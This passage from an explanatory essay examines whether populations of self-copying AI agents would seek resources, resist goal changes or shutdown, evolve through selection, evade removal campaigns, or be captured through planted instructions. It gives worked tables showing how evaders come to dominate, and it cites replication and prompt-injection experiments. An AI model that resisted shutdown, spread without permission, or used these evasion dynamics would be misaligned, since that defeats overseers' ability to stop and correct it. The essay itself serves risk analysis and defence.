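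The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the third premise. Being a billionaire would help most people with their aims, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes a lot of time and usually fails. Similarly, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by collecting resources first. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also considers a perfectly rational agent whose goals are unknown, which he models by assigning each possible outcome a random value. For any two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, so there is no general tendency to seek survival or resources.

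Gallow does find three weaker tendencies. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results, to keep its present goals, and to leave itself more choices later. A simple game illustrates the last tendency. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes of random value, the first is the best one time in ten, so the agent waits on the first day nine times out of ten.

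Accepting shutdown looks a lot like taking the first prize, since both end all later choices. But Gallow shows that a preference for later choices isn't the same as a preference for survival. An agent that prefers later choices would probably play Russian roulette if surviving a round gave it another choice and refusing to play gave it none.

Gallow's argument is a good reply to the claim that almost every possible agent would seize resources. It is less reassuring about an agent that has already spread to thousands of machines, because that agent's goal or instructions have led it to acquire machines. We don't know how far it would go to get more, and we can't find out by reasoning about randomly chosen goals.

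The fourth premise depends on how the agent gets what it needs. It could rent machines lawfully and harm almost nobody. Omohundro says these tendencies are present "unless explicitly counteracted", and developers try to counteract them through training. The intrusions of 2026 suggest that this training is still unreliable.

### Would the agent protect its harmless goal?

Omohundro and Bostrom also expect an agent to resist changes to its goals, because it is less likely to achieve its present goal if it later pursues another. This resistance would be a safeguard in an agent with a harmless goal, although people usually consider it a danger because it would make a badly designed agent hard to correct. In his talk, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and has to guard against a malicious agent that might give it the goal of burning them.

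Gallow partly agrees, having found that in many simple decisions, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to keep them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops the goal of translating books isn't failing at any goal it still has.

If that is right, being rational makes an agent easier to corrupt as well as easier to correct. Current agents seem to have little protection against corruption in any case, as the OpenClaw tests with planted instructions showed.

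### An agent that accepts being stopped

The argument from useful means is much weaker if stopping on request is part of the goal. Gallow mentions the extreme case, in which an agent whose only goal is to end its own existence has no reason to survive. A more practical goal would be to translate books until an authorised person says to stop, and then stop.

An agent that only has to obey the orders it receives could translate more books by blocking the channel that orders to stop arrive through. A safer rule would require each copy to stop unless it gets new permission every day. Copies that lost contact would then stop on their own, and defenders wouldn't have to find them.

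The agent would also have to pass the rule of accepting shutdown on to its copies. Omohundro warns that a system whose designers had made it averse to changing itself might build other agents to do what it couldn't. In the same way, an agent that accepts its own shutdown might set up copies that don't. A copy could also lose the rule by accident. If a faulty edit removed it from one copy in a million, that copy would keep running after all the others had shut down.

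### Selection among copies

A population of agents can become more dangerous even if no copy sets out to change, because natural selection can act on software as well as on animals. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, new ones resemble the ones they came from, and some kinds leave more successors than others. Natural selection follows whenever all three hold.

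Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to deactivate and the other so tied into daily operations that deactivating it would be a nuisance. People are more likely to deactivate the first, so the second gets copied, even if nobody designed it to resist deactivation.

He was writing mainly about systems that companies build and sell. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that people decide which of those systems to copy, much as breeders decide which dogs to breed, and many dog breeds are obedient and gentle. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that developers select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and inclined to flatter its users, with no desire for control.

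These objections are convincing for commercial products, but they depend on people controlling the copying. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that the situation would change if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, which they call "going feral", as when domestic animals escape and breed in the wild. They add that such systems would evolve only with a source of variation, which most computer viruses lack.

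Copying a model's weights produces almost no variation, so it would have to come from elsewhere. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate in complex cells of at most about one in 10 billion DNA letters per generation. At that rate, the 119-gigabyte model from Palisade's experiments would pick up about 95 wrong bits each time it was copied. Ordinary transfer software detects and corrects nearly all such errors, and most of the rest would do nothing or make the model slightly worse.

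| What could vary | Would the next copy inherit it? | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and notes | Yes, if the agent copies them too | Notes from earlier failures raised the success rate in the household-device tests |
| Instructions | Yes | OpenClaw agents reworded a planted instruction as they passed it on |
| Harness code | Yes | The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code |
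| Weights, through further training | Yes | The main replication experiments didn't test this |
| Weights, through a replacement model | Yes | Palisade's Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model, on instruction |

An agent can make these changes on purpose and pass on whatever worked. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, notes that AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that agents can rewrite and recombine their software almost at will and share information quickly.

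Boudry and Friederich are more hopeful about agents that change themselves deliberately. An agent that plans its own improvements acts as its own breeder, so they see no reason to expect the selfishness that blind selection tends to produce. They also argue that selection weakens when lineages keep borrowing from one another, as copies that shared notes would. But an agent can misjudge the effects of its own edits, and edits that happen to help copies survive will become more common whatever their purpose. If the copies share notes, a way to avoid removal could reach the whole population within hours.

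Replacing the model is probably the biggest change an agent could make to itself. As long as the weights stay the same, every copy has whatever restraint the original training gave it, and notes can change its behavior only to a limited extent. When a copy downloads a newer model, a differently trained model, perhaps from another company, interprets the same instructions. An agent trying to preserve its goal would have reason to test the new model carefully before switching to it.

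### How quickly could an honest population turn to crime?

Selection favours copies that earn more, hide better or resist removal, which they can sometimes do without causing harm. But Hendrycks argues that agents with weaker constraints generally have an advantage. An agent that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when it benefits from doing so.

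This advantage could be strong. In the illustrative budget, the number of copies that rented GPUs grew by 10% a day, while the number with the same income that used stolen GPUs grew by 25%. Suppose one copy in 1,000 starts stealing GPUs and passes the habit on. Stealing copies would make up about 4% of the population after 30 days and about 68% after 60. Defenders could keep their share constant by removing 12% of the stealing copies every day and none of the renting ones, but that would be much faster than the clean-up of GameOver Zeus.

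These figures assume that the habit is fully inherited and that stealing has no other disadvantages for the copies. But theft gives the owners of the GPUs a reason to look for the copies. Defenders therefore also affect which copies survive, and they can deliberately favor less harmful ones by going after the worst first, as the governments do in the fictional rogue-replication scenario.

That policy favours copies that look harmless to defenders, and some of those may not be. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their successors while humans decide which ones get resources. If deceiving the humans brings more resources than ability alone would, selection increases both ability and deception. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which also uses a mathematical model, finds a minimum "targeting accuracy"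 below which selection favours no alignment at all. If something similar holds for defenders, removing the worst copies first would make a population more harmless only when defenders could usually identify them.

### How removal changes the mix

Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the copies of an agent best at escaping destruction are the ones that multiply, as with bacteria that resist antibiotics.

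Suppose 1% of 100,000 copies can evade removal and pass this ability on. If defenders did nothing, both the evaders and the other copies would double in number every 3 days, so the evaders would remain at 1%. Now suppose the defenders never find an evader but remove the other copies so quickly that their number halves every 3 days.

| Day | Removable copies | Evaders | Total | Evaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
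| 0 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 49,500 | 2,000 | 51,500 | 4% |
| 6 | 24,750 | 4,000 | 28,750 | 14% |
| 9 | 12,375 | 8,000 | 20,375 | 39% |
| 12 | 6,188 | 16,000 | 22,188 | 72% |
| 15 | 3,094 | 32,000 | 35,094 | 91% |
| 21 | 773 | 128,000 | 128,773 | 99% |

The campaign cuts the number of copies by 80% in the first nine days. By day 21, there are more copies than at the start, and the same method removes almost none of them.

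This result depends on copies inheriting their ability to evade defenders. If evasion is instead luck, and 1% of all new copies land somewhere defenders never look regardless of which copy made them, the total falls to about 4,500 after a month and takes roughly five months to double. A copy that survives on a neglected router, for example, doesn't make its successors harder to find unless it also puts them on neglected routers.

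Copies that survive the removal campaign still have the goals they had before it, which may be as harmless as translating books. But the remaining population is harder to shut down, and any other trait the survivors shared has also become common. If most of them stayed hidden because criminals had modified them, the population would now be mostly copies modified by criminals.

Defenders can avoid much of this by using several unrelated methods at once. If a second, unrelated method also missed 1% of copies, only about 10 of the 100,000 would escape both. Those 10 would need about 40 days to grow back to 100,000, compared with 20 days for the 1,000 that would escape the first method alone. If all the copies rent the same model, cutting off their access to it would work better still, because even a hidden copy needs the model to function.

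Researchers disagree about how soon any of this could happen. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks they overstate how close we are to it. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeals to the principle that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying inexpensive precautions against serious damage. The experiments so far support Boudry on timing. The longest chains of copies in the Toronto tests were seven generations, and nobody has published a test in which a population evolved while defenders were removing it. But the two-type example requires little evolution, only a few copies that already differ.

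### Capture by criminals or other agents

Someone could also deliberately turn harmless copies of an agent into harmful ones. An attacker would need a reason to want the copies, a way to reach them, and a way to change what they do.

People would have an obvious reason to capture the copies, since 100,000 of them running on A100 GPUs use about $1.3 billion worth of computing a year. Changing what the copies do may be easy, because a captor could edit the text file that holds a copy's instructions, and replace the model if it refused the new ones.

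Reaching all the copies is harder. The captor could look for something the copies share, such as an update server or a wallet. Police were able to take over Emotet and GameOver Zeus because the infected computers accepted messages from whoever controlled the right channel. The police used that control to shut the botnets down, but a rival gang could have used it to give new orders.

Capturing an existing population could gain someone more than starting their own, which anyone who can download an open-weight model can do. An existing population comes with machines, accounts and perhaps years of harmless behaviour that have led the authorities to ignore it. A captor with an easy way in would get all of that at once. But if the copies shared nothing, the captor would have to break into each machine separately, which might be no easier than starting afresh.

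The copies also read web pages and messages from strangers, so a captor might need only a planted instruction like those in the OpenClaw tests, rather than a shared server. Other agents could be captors too. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting tasks, some agents locked their rivals out of a shared system.

A channel that reaches every copy of an agent makes the agent easier to stop, but a thief who gained control of the channel could direct all the copies. The designer can reduce this risk by making the channel accept only a stop command, and only with a digital signature that outsiders can't forge. A thief who stole the signing key could then shut down the population but not redirect it.

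### What would keep a population harmless, and could outsiders check?

HUN-REN reports that Müller and his co-authors want humans to keep absolute and complete control over how AI systems reproduce. A population that spreads without permission has already broken that rule, so people would have to rely on weaker conditions.

| Condition | How outsiders could check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
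| All copies have the same weights, instructions and harness | Compare the files of captured copies | Copies that avoid capture |
| Copies stop without fresh permission | Withhold permission from a captured copy | Copies that have lost the rule |
| Nobody can send the copies new instructions | Read the harness code and try forged messages | Instructions hidden in text that the copies read |
| Breaking the law brings no extra growth | Trace payments and look for hijacked machines | Thefts that nobody notices |
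| Removal doesn't favour hidden copies | Compare how long different kinds of copies survive | Copies that defenders never found |

Rana and Singh (2026) propose a formal assessment of this kind in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. It would cover the whole system around a model, because testing the model alone can't show whether its copies vary and pass on their differences. This is sensible, since most of the likely variation is in notes, instructions and code.

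The hardest problem is getting a random sample. If investigators compared 300 copies picked at random and found no differences, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all copies differed. That calculation doesn't apply to captured copies, because they aren't picked at random. In the two-type example, defenders could examine all 99,000 removable copies and never see an evader.

Investigators could get a fairer sample by setting up vulnerable machines as bait and examining the copies that arrive. Evaders multiply as fast as the others, so their successors should reach the bait in proportion to their numbers, unless they can recognise it. With 100 arrivals on the first day of the example, investigators would have about a 37% chance of seeing no evaders. Nine days later, evaders would make up 39% of the population, so investigators would have to repeat the sampling every few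 days while they left the copies running.
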